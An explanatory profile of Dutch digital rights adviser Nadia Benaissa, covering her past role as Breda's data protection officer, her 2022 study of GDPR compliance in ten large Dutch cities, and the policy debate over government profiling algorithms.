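# Nadia Benaissa: her career and her work at Bits of Freedom

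## Who is Nadia Benaissa, and how did she come to Bits of Freedom?

Nadia Benaissa is a policy adviser at Bits of Freedom, a digital rights foundation in Amsterdam, where she works on algorithms, artificial intelligence and privacy law. She is a lawyer by training, and before she joined the foundation she supervised the handling of personal data inside a Dutch city government. The Bits of Freedom staff page listed her as a policy adviser on 8 May 2026. The latest dated evidence that she holds the post is an article of 3 June 2026, written with her colleague Alice Dallinga. *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* (Benaissa and Dallinga, 2026) calls on the government to stop using profiling algorithms, which use people's characteristics to estimate a risk, such as fraud, and select whom to check.

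### From Breda to Bits of Freedom

On 4 February 2022, Benaissa appeared before a Dutch Senate committee studying the gap between anti-discrimination law on paper and in practice. In the transcript, the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek* (2022), she introduces herself as "juriste van huis uit", a lawyer by training. *Juriste* covers anyone with a legal education and does not imply that she practised in court. Her own words are good evidence that she studied law, but she mentioned no university, degree or year of graduation, and her staff listing and podcast biography leave them out too.

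The earliest dated record of her career is a privacy statement from the municipality of Breda, a city in the south of the Netherlands. It names her as the municipality's data protection officer, the person who independently checks an organisation's compliance with privacy law and advises on it. The statement is dated 29 January 2018 and was last checked on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, so she held the post by then at the latest. The statement does not show when she started or left.

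Two other sources are consistent with this. An undated biography from the podcast Future Based describes her as a former municipal data protection officer, a human rights advocate and a writer, but does not name the municipality. *De staat van privacy bij gemeenten* (Benaissa, 2022), her study of GDPR compliance in the ten largest Dutch cities, discloses in an afterword that the policy adviser involved in the research had once been data protection officer at one of them. Benaissa is the only author on the cover, and Breda is one of the ten cities.

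According to the afterword, this experience helped in interpreting the documents and putting them in perspective, while the findings rest only on what the cities supplied. The disclosure is useful but does not name the city. The study draws on reports by Breda's data protection officer from 2018 onwards and quotes one from 2019 at some length, without naming the officer. Benaissa may have written some of that material herself, but readers cannot tell from the study.

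The date of her move is uncertain. She told the senators in February 2022 that she had worked at Bits of Freedom "sinds een aantal jaar" (for a number of years). If that means at least two, she arrived between the middle of 2018 and early 2020. Her study of the cities appeared in May 2022, and *Monthly update on human rights tech January 2023* (2023), from Bits of Freedom, refers to "our own Nadia Benaissa". Her name is also on a paper about the supervision of algorithms that Bits of Freedom (2023) published that July. Her title is legal policy adviser in the Senate transcript and "Policy Advisor" on the 2026 staff page, but her job may not have changed.

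These sources do not include the month she joined, any job she held before Breda, her reason for leaving local government, or her own account of why she turned to digital rights.

### What a data protection officer does

The GDPR, which the Dutch call the AVG, replaced the older Dutch data protection act in 2018. It covers practically anything an organisation can do with information traceable to a person, from collecting and storing it to looking it up. Organisations must be able to account for what they do with this information. They must keep a processing register, a record of what personal data they process and why, and assess the risks of certain kinds of processing before they begin. Anyone may file an access request to see what data an organisation holds on them, and may ask it to correct or delete that data. The organisation has one month to answer, which it may extend by two more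 if requests are complex or numerous.

Two supervisors oversee all this. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the national privacy regulator, is outside the organisation and can impose fines of millions of euros. The data protection officer works inside the organisation and can only check, report and advise.

The internal supervisor matters a good deal in a city. Municipalities hold data on their residents from birth to death, some of it very sensitive, and they mostly process it under a legal duty, without asking residents for consent. Residents who distrust the city's record-keeping can't go elsewhere, as a web shop's customers can, unless they move.

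Before the GDPR, Dutch cities could choose whether to have such an officer. *Rol en taken van de FG*, a guide by Kwaliteitsinstituut Nederlandse Gemeenten for the association of Dutch municipalities, explained that the new law would make the post compulsory and urged cities to fill it in good time. It also warned that the officer's place in the organisation would determine how much the officer could achieve. Benaissa held the post in Breda when the obligation took effect.

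Much of the law on the post concerns independence, because the officer has to judge the work of the people who run the organisation, who are also the officer's employer. The GDPR therefore forbids the employer to instruct the officer on how to carry out the task, or to dismiss the officer for carrying it out. The organisation must also involve the officer properly and in time in any matter involving personal data. In her study, Benaissa concludes from these rules that there should be no layers of management above the officer, and that the officer should be free to move through the whole organisation and report directly to its top.

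She adds that the officer should not do executive work. An officer who sets up a data system and then inspects it is checking their own work, or "inspecting their own meat" in the Dutch expression she uses, so a city needs other privacy staff for the daily work. Gemeente Deventer's privacy policy, *Actualisatie Privacybeleidskader* (2025), sets out the officer's position in a separate statute for the same reason. This separation is easy to lose when staff are short. In Breda, the privacy team had no team leader in 2019, and colleagues began informally treating the data protection officer as one. She objected in her annual report that this was incompatible with supervision.

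Breda gave the post some formal weight. Gemeente Breda's data protection policy makes the city accountable first to the officer and the city council. Under the city's mandate rules for 2019, department heads could take decisions under the GDPR only after seeking the officer's advice. However, if management ignores that advice, the officer can repeat it in later reports but cannot force the city to act.

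An advocate outside government has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Bits of Freedom can choose its subjects, publish its findings and argue that the law should change, which is not an internal supervisor's job. But it lacks access to internal documents. To study the ten cities, Benaissa had to use the Dutch freedom of information act to obtain their data protection officers' reports, the sort of document that had once been part of her own work.

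Benaissa also speaks as an advocate, and others hear her that way. During the Senate hearing, the chair interrupted to ask her for more factual description, because the committee wanted to understand how things worked and not only what Bits of Freedom thought of them. The request was fair, although she had been answering a direct question about her opinion.

Later in the same hearing she talked about employees who raise the alarm from within. She said that many people at the tax authority had warned that its treatment of families was unlawful, and that police officers who reported abuses had lost their jobs. Such people have to choose between staying true to their own judgement and being sure they can keep paying the rent or the mortgage. She was answering a question about the police and did not mention Breda, so it is not clear that these remarks also explain her own move.

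### Bits of Freedom and its policy advisers

Bits of Freedom was founded in 1999. It suspended its work in 2006 for lack of money and resumed in August 2009. Today its funding comes from thousands of individual donors, several dozen corporate supporters, charitable funds and project subsidies. It refuses money from governments and Big Tech to protect its independence. Adessium, one of the foundations that support it, has published a profile titled *Bits of Freedom*. A board acts as employer and oversees the finances, and an advisory board of outside experts meets twice a year to advise on strategy.

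Bits of Freedom remains small. When it announced its first managing director in early 2025, it said it had just hired its sixteenth employee and still could not do everything it wanted to (Bits of Freedom, 2025). The staff page of May 2026 lists fourteen people, four of them policy advisers. Hundreds of volunteers help each year.

Bits of Freedom's *What we do* divides the organisation's work into research, movement building, campaigns, lobbying and legal action. Movement building means helping other civil society groups gain more influence over decisions about technology. Its best-known campaign is probably the Big Brother Award, a mock prize for violating privacy. DutchNews' *Justice minister given Big Brother award over terror list errors* (2024) reported that a recent winner, justice minister Dilan Yeşilgöz, received it over the treatment of people whom the authorities had wrongly put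 on terror watch lists. In one case, Spanish police arrested a man from Tilburg in his hotel room while he was travelling to Morocco with his family, and he spent eight weeks in detention. His lawyers said the information about him was wrong.

A policy adviser at Bits of Freedom is responsible for a field and may use any of these methods in it. Lotje Beek works on Big Tech and online platforms, and her conference biography, PublicSpaces' *Lotje Beek*, mentions a court case that the foundation won against Meta under the EU's Digital Services Act. Lotte Houwing leads the work on government surveillance. According to her about:intel profile, she filed a successful complaint against the Dutch intelligence agencies for unlawfully keeping bulk datasets.

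Benaissa told the Senate that she works mainly on algorithms and artificial intelligence, and also on privacy and the GDPR. In early 2022 she spent much of her time commenting on draft European legislation. She was in contact with Dutch policymakers and with Dutch and European politicians, but not with the police, whose use of algorithms was the subject of the Senate hearing. Her job also included making the public more aware of what technology can do to human rights. She has also written for newspapers. The author listing for her article with Dallinga connects her with *NRC* and *de Volkskrant*, two national dailies.

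The draft she was commenting on became the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. Bits of Freedom did part of this work through European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations to which it belongs.

Her requests reflected her experience with the GDPR. The regulation requires an impact assessment before risky processing of personal data begins, and she told the senators she wanted a similar test, covering human rights as a whole, before anyone puts an algorithm to use. She also saw a warning in the GDPR, a strong law that in her view worked less well than it should have, partly because the Dutch regulator had too little money and too few staff to enforce it.

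The foundation has grouped its work for 2025 to 2027 into four programmes, on young people, security, civic space and bodily integrity. The security programme is the closest to Benaissa's subject. It aims to end government discrimination through data processing, whether intentional or not.

Much of this work stems from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Bits of Freedom described it in EDRi's *We want more than "symbolic" gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021). The authority made families repay tens of thousands of euros. Parents lost their jobs, marriages broke up and some families lost their homes. Many of the victims were people of colour. Those who asked how the authority had reached its decision received files with page after page blacked out. The authority used self-learning algorithms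 to profile residents, and after repeated denials it admitted that it had treated dual nationality as a marker of likely fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned two months before a scheduled election. Bits of Freedom considered the resignation too little. It argued that people had chosen the risk markers, so blaming "the system" excused those responsible.

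In her 2022 study, Benaissa points to an earlier, more mundane failure in the same affair. The tax authority should have deleted its data on dual nationality in 2014 but kept it, so the data was still available when the authority looked for fraud.

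## What did her study of privacy in ten Dutch cities find?

In *De staat van privacy bij gemeenten*, a study she wrote for Bits of Freedom dated 25 May 2022, Benaissa concluded that the ten largest Dutch municipalities still did not have their data protection in order four years after the GDPR began to apply. Their processing registers had gaps, residents often waited too long for answers to access requests, and almost every city had too few privacy staff.

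The ten cities are Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Groningen, Tilburg, Almere, Breda and Nijmegen. Together they process the data of about 3.8 million people. Benaissa chose large cities partly because smaller municipalities often outsource work to them and follow their example.

She used the freedom of information act to ask each city for every report by its data protection officer since 2017, its reports on information security, and the internal replies to both. She also searched the websites of the cities, their councils and their local audit offices. She left security leaks out of the study because publishing them could harm residents.

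The officers' reports were a good source because many officers repeated their warnings year after year, so Benaissa could often see whether a city had acted on them. But the officers used no common format. Some gave open warnings, while others, as she noted, seemed to choose their words very carefully. A city with a blunt officer may therefore look worse in the study than a city with a cautious one.

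### What the officers had reported

All ten cities had started a processing register. Utrecht had a project team working on GDPR compliance from 2016 and published its register in 2018. Most others were slower. Eindhoven had still not fully recorded 15% of its processing in 2021. Departments in Almere did not know what they had to do to keep the register up to date. Every year from 2018 to 2021, Breda received advice to make "the basics in order" its main priority. Rotterdam's officer judged the register inadequate in 2019. The city's top management then gave it priority, and the city finished it in 2020. Benaissa inferred from such differences that progress depended on whether directors cared about the work and freed staff for it.

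Only Rotterdam supplied percentages for access requests. It answered 45% on time in 2019 and 77% of 153 requests in 2020. The 2019 figure is hard to reconcile with the officer's interim reports, which said that nearly half of answers were late in June and 30% in November. Benaissa gives all three numbers without explaining the difference, but 2020 was better than any of them. Amsterdam handled 130 requests in 2019 and 120 in 2020, but its report didn't state how many it answered on time. A 2019 evaluation in Breda found that the city missed deadlines, communicated badly with applicants and had no set procedure, and the 2021 report showed little progress. Nijmegen had developed a procedure early and was coping. Benaissa's general finding that residents often wait too long is plausible, but it is based on percentages from one city and officers' descriptions from the others.

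Breda expanded its privacy team to 3.5 full-time posts in early 2019, but absences soon cut it to 1.5. In Rotterdam, the data protection officer asked for more resources and top management agreed that the city needed extra staff, but the mayor and aldermen turned down most of the request. In 2018, Nijmegen made one person both data protection officer and chief information security officer, although the data protection officer is supposed to check the security officer's work. Utrecht, by contrast, funded five new privacy and security officers and a chief privacy officer in 2020.

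Only four of the ten cities (Amsterdam, Utrecht, Eindhoven and Groningen) actively shared the officers' reports with their councils, which can call the mayor and aldermen to account. None of the ten local audit offices had completed a study of the GDPR, although four had looked into information security. Benaissa advised cities to publish their registers and the officers' reports, and to respond to each report by stating which advice they would follow and why they would not follow the rest.

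### Running before they can walk

The study's best-known line is that cities adopting new technology "want to run before they can walk". If the register has gaps, nobody can check whether the city may still keep the unrecorded data, whether the data are correct, or whether the city protects them well enough. Once the city feeds the same data into an algorithm, any error or unlawfully kept record carries over into the result, which may decide whom the city investigates. Benaissa therefore advised cities not to start using algorithms or big data until their records were in order.

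She had good evidence that cities were expanding their data-driven work while falling behind on privacy rules. The officer in The Hague wrote in 2020 that the city had not completed the regulator's ten-step plan for the GDPR, two years after promising to, while its ambitions for data-driven work had grown. The broadcaster NOS had found at least 25 municipalities using predictive systems and algorithms, for instance to detect benefit fraud or to help people in debt. Her example of the harm that can follow, however, was the tax authority and its data on dual nationality. She documented no case in the ten cities where a gap in the register had caused an algorithm to make an error, so she was warning about a risk.

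In PONT Data&Privacy's *Cabinet expects 'concrete plan' for Avg compliance* (2022), Menno Weij, a privacy expert at the accountancy firm BDO, called the criticism about registers bureaucratic quibbling. He argued that things go wrong when a city processes data without a proper legal basis, and that a city that has a good basis but leaves some data out of its register is at most a little sloppy.

Weij is right that an incomplete register does not prove unlawful processing, and Benaissa did not show that any of the ten cities lacked a legal basis. But a city also uses the register to find out whether it has a legal basis, so a city that does not know what data it processes can hardly be confident that all of its processing is lawful.

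### How far the findings reach

The material was uneven. Almere blacked out a large part of its documents, and Tilburg had no officer's reports to send. Some of the evidence was old. The study's information on Groningen's register comes from a report covering 2018, and Benaissa could not tell from the documents what the city had done since. She relied almost entirely on documents, though she learned of Tilburg's staff shortage, for example, in a conversation with the city. She did not inspect registers herself or send trial access requests. The afterword discloses that she had once worked for one of the cities.

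In the afterword, Benaissa wrote that a small organisation could not test compliance with the whole GDPR, so she limited the study to the parts that matter most to residents. She said she could not establish how well the cities complied with the law overall, and that some might have improved since their last reports.

Public accounts of the study soon left out these reservations. Bits of Freedom announced the study on 24 May 2022 under a headline stating that municipalities do not comply sufficiently with the privacy law. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bouchallikh (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022) records a written question that cites the announcement. According to the question, Bits of Freedom had concluded that nine of the ten largest municipalities fell short and only Utrecht complied.

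The study contains no such count. One breach is enough to show that a city breaks the law, so the headline is defensible for cities with incomplete registers or missed deadlines. It is harder to defend for Utrecht, because showing that a city complies would require checking it against the whole law. Benaissa called Utrecht the exception only when discussing registers, and she also reported that the city had lacked the staff to answer access requests on time until it moved the requests to another department.

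### What the government conceded

Leijten, a Socialist Party member of the lower house, submitted questions about the study on 2 June 2022. Kauthar Bouchallikh, a member for the green party GroenLinks, did the same on 9 June. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered both sets of questions on 2 September.

In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022), Van Huffelen accepted that information management in the ten cities was not in order. Leijten asked whether cities should get the basics right before they start data-driven work, and Van Huffelen said they should. She also saw the danger of cities using algorithms to find fraud while their data protection was deficient.

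She explained her yes by saying only that existing rules also apply to experiments, which falls short of Benaissa's advice to wait. When Leijten asked her to forbid predictive algorithms until they had passed a test, she pointed to existing law and to the AI Act, which was still in preparation. She added that the government itself does not supervise municipalities' compliance with the GDPR.

She promised Bouchallikh that she would talk with the municipalities and their association, and she expected them to produce a concrete plan for complying with the GDPR. She did not dispute the figure of nine in ten. She also announced registers of government algorithms, which the law would eventually require.

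Van Huffelen refused to give way on funding. Bouchallikh had suggested that data protection officers and the Dutch Data Protection Authority were both short of money, and Benaissa had made the same complaint about the authority in the Senate. Van Huffelen replied that the consultancy KPMG had estimated in 2020 that the authority needed between €19 million and €45 million a year. Its budget was €28.7 million in 2022 and would rise to €35 million in 2027, not counting its new task of supervising algorithms. The government did not consider the budget too low because it was within KPMG's range.

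The arithmetic is correct, but a range that wide could justify very different regulators. Three months later, in *Naleving van de AVG door overheden*, Winter, Geertsema and colleagues (2022) reported that the authority had only two employees to proactively oversee the entire government sector. They recommended strengthening it.

The justice ministry's research centre, WODC, commissioned their research from the firm Pro Facto. Ministers had agreed on it in June 2021, so it was not a response to Benaissa. It is still a useful check on her work because the researchers used a different method. They studied nine public bodies, including three municipalities, and interviewed privacy staff and managers as well as reading documents. One of the municipalities was among the country's four largest cities, all of which are in Benaissa's sample.

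Winter and colleagues found much the same obstacles as Benaissa: unfilled privacy posts, officers drawn into work that was not theirs, and risk assessments that came too late. Their overall judgement was milder, as they found that compliance was improving, though not yet at the desired level, and that organisations rarely chose to break the rules. Still, policy goals often took priority over privacy, especially in the municipalities and the ministry they studied. They studied only three municipalities and did not directly observe what employees did with data, so they could not determine how common the failures were.

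### Municipal compliance since 2022

The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since taken a more negative view. In its 2024 review of government bodies, *Sectorbeeld Overheid*, it acknowledged some progress but reported that municipalities were testing the limits of the GDPR and seemed to be crossing them more often. This was usually because they knew too little about the law, but some knowingly set it aside to fight crime or keep public order. The regulator also found that public bodies consulted their data protection officers too late or ignored their advice without giving reasons. A regulator mostly hears about things that go wrong, so the review is better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often they happen.

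The problems were serious in Eindhoven, one of Benaissa's ten cities. On 1 March 2023, in *AP intensifies oversight of Eindhoven municipality*, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced closer supervision because of signs that the city reported data breaches late or not at all, skipped compulsory risk assessments and kept residents' data too long. The city's improvement plan had not removed the regulator's concerns. The supervision lasted until March 2025. In a letter setting out the conditions for ending it, the regulator called a proper position for the data protection officer essential to further progress. Eindhoven had been one of the four cities that shared their officers' reports with the council, and it also published them, but this openness evidently did not solve its problems.

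Bits of Freedom returned to the same ten cities in 2025 with another author. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, asked them for the impact assessments of algorithms used in welfare and law enforcement to profile people for risk or detect fraud. By law, a city has four weeks to decide on such a request and can extend that by two. According to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), only Nijmegen met the four-week term, although two cities stayed within the law according to the study's own summary. Rotterdam did not reply even to a formal notice of default, then published documents without comment seven months after the request. Breda and The Hague had sent nothing after more than six months. Tilburg had listed thirteen algorithms in the national register but had no impact assessments.

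In the end Bagchi could examine eleven applications from Amsterdam, Utrecht, Groningen and Nijmegen. The cities had mostly considered how to collect no more data than they needed and how long to keep it. They did worse on legal basis, which Weij had considered decisive. Bagchi found no legal basis for some applications and a weak one for others. Amsterdam officials working on a project to find residents in poverty recorded that they were still looking for a legal basis and were really ahead of the legislator.

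She also cites a 2024 investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money into Breda, which had searched data on poor neighbourhoods for signs of fraud and then made intrusive home visits. The city knew it had no legal basis for this and ignored its data protection officer's advice. Bagchi doesn't name the officer or date the advice, so nothing connects the episode to Benaissa's time there.

Bagchi concluded that municipalities still fail to meet even the basic requirements of the GDPR. This is fair for the cities that could not produce an impact assessment or a legal basis, but documents from four cities are not enough to support it for all ten, and she concedes that her picture is incomplete. Her study also cannot show whether things have improved since 2022, because she did not ask again about access requests or the completeness of registers. Her report does not mention the concrete plan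 that Van Huffelen had expected. The algorithm register opened in December 2022, but registration was still voluntary three years later, and Breda and Nijmegen had entered nothing.

On 3 February 2026 the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Delft and Ede, two cities outside the study's sample, €25,000 each for holding reports on their Muslim communities. The reports, by an outside research firm, covered 16 people in Delft and 34 in Ede and recorded their religious beliefs and family ties. In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete* (2026), the regulator established that neither city had a legal basis for this, and both admitted it. It kept Delft's fine low partly because national politicians and the central government had helped put pressure on municipalities, and because the city had since accounted for its conduct. Delft's violation ended in October 2021, before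 Benaissa's study appeared, so the fine shows how one city handled sensitive data in the years she examined but doesn't measure compliance today.

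## What does she want done about government profiling algorithms?

In 2023 Benaissa wanted the Dutch Data Protection Authority to supervise profiling far more strictly. She explained why in a paper she signed for Bits of Freedom on 22 June. The authority had asked for the paper ahead of an exploratory session on 3 July. By June 2026 she and Alice Dallinga were telling the government to stop using profiling algorithms.

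### The argument of the 2023 paper

Benaissa argued that some agencies discriminate knowingly. The tax authority decided to add nationality to its algorithm, which contributed to the childcare benefits scandal. The foreign ministry used an algorithm to assess visa applications and disregarded its own data protection officer's criticism of it. The tax authority chose to treat people differently, while the ministry accepted a risk it had been warned about. Benaissa counts both as conscious choices, which is reasonable if the question is who should answer for the result.

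The visa case also shows the weakness of the post she once held in Breda, where the officer could advise but not compel. In *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022), the Rathenau Instituut, which advises parliament on technology, had recommended that agencies enable the officer to supervise profiling firmly.

Benaissa still holds this view. She told Prins (2026), in *Nadia Benaissa (Bits of Freedom): 'Algoritmes versterken vooroordelen'*, published on 3 December, that algorithms discriminate, sometimes deliberately and sometimes not. Her example was DUO, the agency that pays student grants, which used an algorithm to choose students for fraud investigations. The case also appears in *Principes voor profilering* (2026) by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission that the government set up partly because of the childcare benefits scandal. Students with a migration background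 were more likely to be checked, and in 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule hits one group harder. The case is therefore better evidence of unintended discrimination than of deliberate discrimination.

She also wrote that agencies treat figures as objective, although they partly record earlier injustice. Statistics on women's careers reflect discrimination against pregnant employees, and crime figures for migrant groups reflect ethnic profiling by the police. An agency that feeds such figures into a system without this context makes the problem worse and harder to see. People then have to watch out for both racist police officers and the algorithm used to send officers out.

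In an invented example, two districts each have 1,000 households on benefits, and 50 households in each have broken a rule. Inspectors check 400 randomly chosen households in the first district and 100 in the second. They find about 20 offenders in the first and 5 in the second, so the records show four times as many offenders in the first district, although both have the same number. If a system then divides the next 500 checks in proportion to recorded offences, it sends 400 to the first district again and the pattern repeats. If it sends all 500 there, inspectors find about 25 offenders in the first district and record none in the second. In the first round alone, inspectors check about 380 households in the first district that have done nothing wrong, compared with about 95 in the second.

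An analyst who divided the number of offenders found by the number of checks would get 5% in both districts and spot the mistake. This works only because the inspectors chose at random within each district and someone counted the checks. The example assumes that both districts have the same offence rate. Where the rates differ, part of the gap in the records is real, but no one can tell from the records alone how much.

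Benaissa's third complaint was that people often suspect an algorithm has harmed them but cannot prove it. The blacked-out files in the childcare benefits scandal support her point. According to the state commission, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, had the legal powers to investigate the tax authority's methods over a longer period. With access to the records, the institute found that parents of non-Dutch origin were considerably more likely to come under scrutiny than parents of Dutch origin, which individual parents could not have shown.

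Benaissa argued that agencies take risks because citizens bear the damage. She wrote that organisations seemed able to do this with impunity, which was too strong, because the regulator had fined the tax authority in December 2021 over its childcare benefit checks and again in April 2022 over its fraud signalling database. But these fines come out of public money, so they may do little to deter the people who make the decisions.

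### What she asked of the regulator

Benaissa argues that government decisions must always be transparent, explainable and open to checking, and that if a technology does not allow this, the government should not use it to make decisions. People need to know how an agency reached a decision before they can discuss it or fight it in court.

The rule would exclude some complex systems but would not prevent discrimination by itself. An agency can easily explain a simple points system that gives extra points for a foreign nationality. The rule would make such a system easier to challenge, but someone would still have to bring the challenge.

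Her three demands to the regulator were meant to help with that:

- a supervisor that people can approach with questions, complaints and concerns about algorithms;
- enforced transparency and explanation, so that others can check whether a system is lawful;
- active supervision, in which organisations that break the rules have to answer for it.

She addressed them to the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, the regulator's department for coordinating the supervision of algorithms. It was closed to citizens and had no additional powers, so in her view it was not really an algorithm supervisor. Amnesty International (2023) reported that the department itself had found a lack of mature, binding instruments for monitoring risky algorithms.

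The regulator's role has grown since then. In April 2024 it announced that it would supervise the tax authority more intensively for five years, covering risk models and possible discrimination. The cabinet's plan for supervising compliance with the AI Act, in Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), makes the regulator responsible for banned AI and for high-risk AI in areas such as benefits, law enforcement and migration.

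These tasks will not cover all profiling, because the AI Act leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. According to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann's explanatory memorandum in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, 14 ministries had identified 273 algorithms with a significant impact, of which only 13 count as high-risk AI. The GDPR still applies to the others when they process personal data.

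### SyRI and the tools that followed

Benaissa cited SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, as an example of agencies that don't restrain themselves. Public bodies combined their files on people, including data on work, income and housing. Software compared the combined data with a secret risk model and flagged people for possible investigation. The district court in The Hague stopped the system in February 2020. It accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

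In her 2023 paper, Benaissa complained that municipalities had kept using comparable fraud detection algorithms. She didn't name a city there, though she had mentioned Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm earlier in the paper. The ruling was about the SyRI law, so it did not automatically make every similar tool illegal. A city still had to show that its tool had a legal basis and that outsiders could check it. Bits of Freedom later studied municipal algorithms and found that some applications had a weak legal basis or none.

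The rules that allowed SyRI remained after the system ended. On 31 August 2026 the social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) sent parliament a draft decree that would remove them, along with its *Reactie op verzoek commissie over toezenden conceptbesluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW (Kamerstuk 36799)* (2026). The draft could still change because the cabinet had not yet discussed it.

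### From stricter supervision to a halt

Benaissa wanted the AI Act to ban AI applications that seriously threaten human rights, and the regulator to pay special attention to profiling with a high risk of unlawful discrimination. The 2023 paper did not propose ending all government profiling.

Bits of Freedom's programme for 2025 to 2027 had a similar limit. *Only social algorithms in the social domain* announced research on municipal algorithms and a campaign with residents to make cities stop using "unsafe" ones. The organisation also planned to work with welfare organisations to map the problems that government data use causes them. It introduced these plans with the tax authority's Risk Analysis Model, which had violated privacy law for twenty years.

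Benaissa and Dallinga's headline of 3 June 2026 goes further than either text. It translates as "The government must stop using profiling algorithms", with no exception for safe or well-supervised ones. They also address the demand to the government, whereas in 2023 Benaissa asked the regulator to act.

The organisation's wording has since varied somewhat. Seven weeks later, Dallinga invited people who had experienced government profiling to a workshop to turn their experiences into maps for an atlas. The invitation, Bits of Freedom's *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026), states the goal as ending "discriminatory" data-driven profiling. This differs from the earlier demand only if some government profiling does not discriminate.

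Bits of Freedom has taken a position close to a general ban. It belongs to a working group that is drafting a Dutch technical standard for testing profiling algorithms. The group could not agree on whether indirect discrimination by race, which in Dutch law includes ethnic origin, can be justified. The majority leaves room in theory for an objective justification, meaning a legitimate aim pursued by suitable and necessary means. Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International and the anti-profiling organisation Controle Alt Delete replied that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling. They want the standard to focus on preventing unequal treatment and leave no room for justifying it.

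The state commission had already called for a halt when Benaissa and Dallinga's article appeared. The commission's report dates from 7 May 2026, according to links published by Privacy First, a Dutch privacy foundation. The commission wants the government to end its current data-driven profiling and limit the further spread of such profiling. Agencies could check people at random instead, or check everyone. The commission accepts some use of data on origin, because such data can reveal inequality if people consent to their use. If the government continues profiling, the commission says it must prove in advance that its systems do not discriminate and must keep monitoring them.

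Amnesty goes even further, and wants a ban on risk profiling algorithms in government and an immediate halt until the ban comes, Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International* on 15 June. In its report, which focuses on law enforcement, social security and migration, Amnesty concludes that better data cannot remove the bias in these areas. Removing ethnicity or postcode from a dataset doesn't help enough, because spending patterns or housing can reveal much the same information. Agencies also lack reliable data on who has committed fraud, so they may train a system on honest mistakes in benefit applications.

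### The case for keeping and testing risk selection

Part of the case against a halt comes from the regulator Benaissa had addressed. In October 2024 it advised the government on Article 22 of the GDPR, which forbids decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. The government's summary is in Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). An agency may let an algorithm choose which files its staff examine, without a specific law for it, if it meets five conditions. It must:

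- investigate and deal with possible discrimination beforehand;
- test for discrimination periodically;
- ensure that legal consequences follow only after meaningful human review;
- ensure that selection has no other significant effect on the person;
- let the person know about the selection if a decision follows.

The practical argument for risk selection is that agencies cannot examine every file. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), it can also help people by catching errors early, and it spares others needless fraud checks.

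In another invented example, 5% of files contain a serious error. An agency that picks files at random must check 1,000 to find 50 errors, so it needlessly checks 950 people. With a tool that raises the success rate to 15%, it finds the same 50 errors in about 333 checks and needlessly checks 283 people. Without the tool, the agency would have to check many more innocent people or miss more errors.

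Two members of the lower house, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, want to keep these benefits and make testing compulsory. Their bill covers any set of rules a computer uses to estimate the risk that someone will break a rule. Agencies would have to examine the design of each algorithm and measure its effects on different groups. The tests would also look for characteristics, such as postcode, income and household composition, that seem neutral but together disadvantage a protected group. Agencies would publish the results in the national algorithm register and mention the profiling in their letters to citizens.

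The bill would meet much of Benaissa's demand for transparency. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann drew on advice from the foundation Algorithm Audit and informal talks with staff of the regulator, the human rights institute and Amnesty, so they had heard the critics. But they state that risk profiling can make social provision more effective, efficient and affordable.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that profiling can discriminate. The ministry calls discrimination an inherent risk of risk selection, because these tools are meant to distinguish between files. The sides disagree about whether agencies can reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and about what should happen until agencies show that they can.

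Human review can prevent a false accusation, but it does not make the checks equal, because officials see only the files that the system selected. In the example of the two districts, careful officials could clear all 380 innocent households in the first district, and the checks would still be unequal. How much this matters depends on the type of check. A second look at a form barely affects the applicant, while a fraud investigation can be frightening even for someone who is cleared.

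Testing deals with the inequality more directly. The human rights institute's findings on the childcare benefit checks show that investigators can measure unequal selection, at least afterwards. However, testing for ethnic discrimination requires data on ethnic origin or a good substitute, and the GDPR generally forbids agencies to use such data. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the regulator decided in September 2026 that the tax authority may use sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases.

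The OxRec algorithm, which the probation service uses about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending, is evidence for both sides. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported software errors, outdated data and variables that could lead to indirect discrimination. Compulsory tests might have caught these faults. But a test achieves little if the agency may ignore the result. The probation service received warnings about possible discrimination in 2020 and took no concrete measures in the following years, which is the behaviour Benaissa complained about in 2023.

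Neither side of the debate has much evidence on whether profiling works. The state commission found that agencies often cannot show that it works better than random checks. To support its benefits, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann cite a 2015 ruling by the highest court for social security cases, not a measurement of results. Amnesty considers a better success rate than random selection a superficial measure, because agencies should show that their predictions produce the promised social benefit. That is a high standard, and Amnesty's claim that such systems will inevitably discriminate goes beyond the cases it has studied. A tool that reliably found more errors with fewer checks would have some value. But an agency can find out whether a tool does this only by comparing it with random checks, so the commission's alternative would also provide the evidence that the government lacks.

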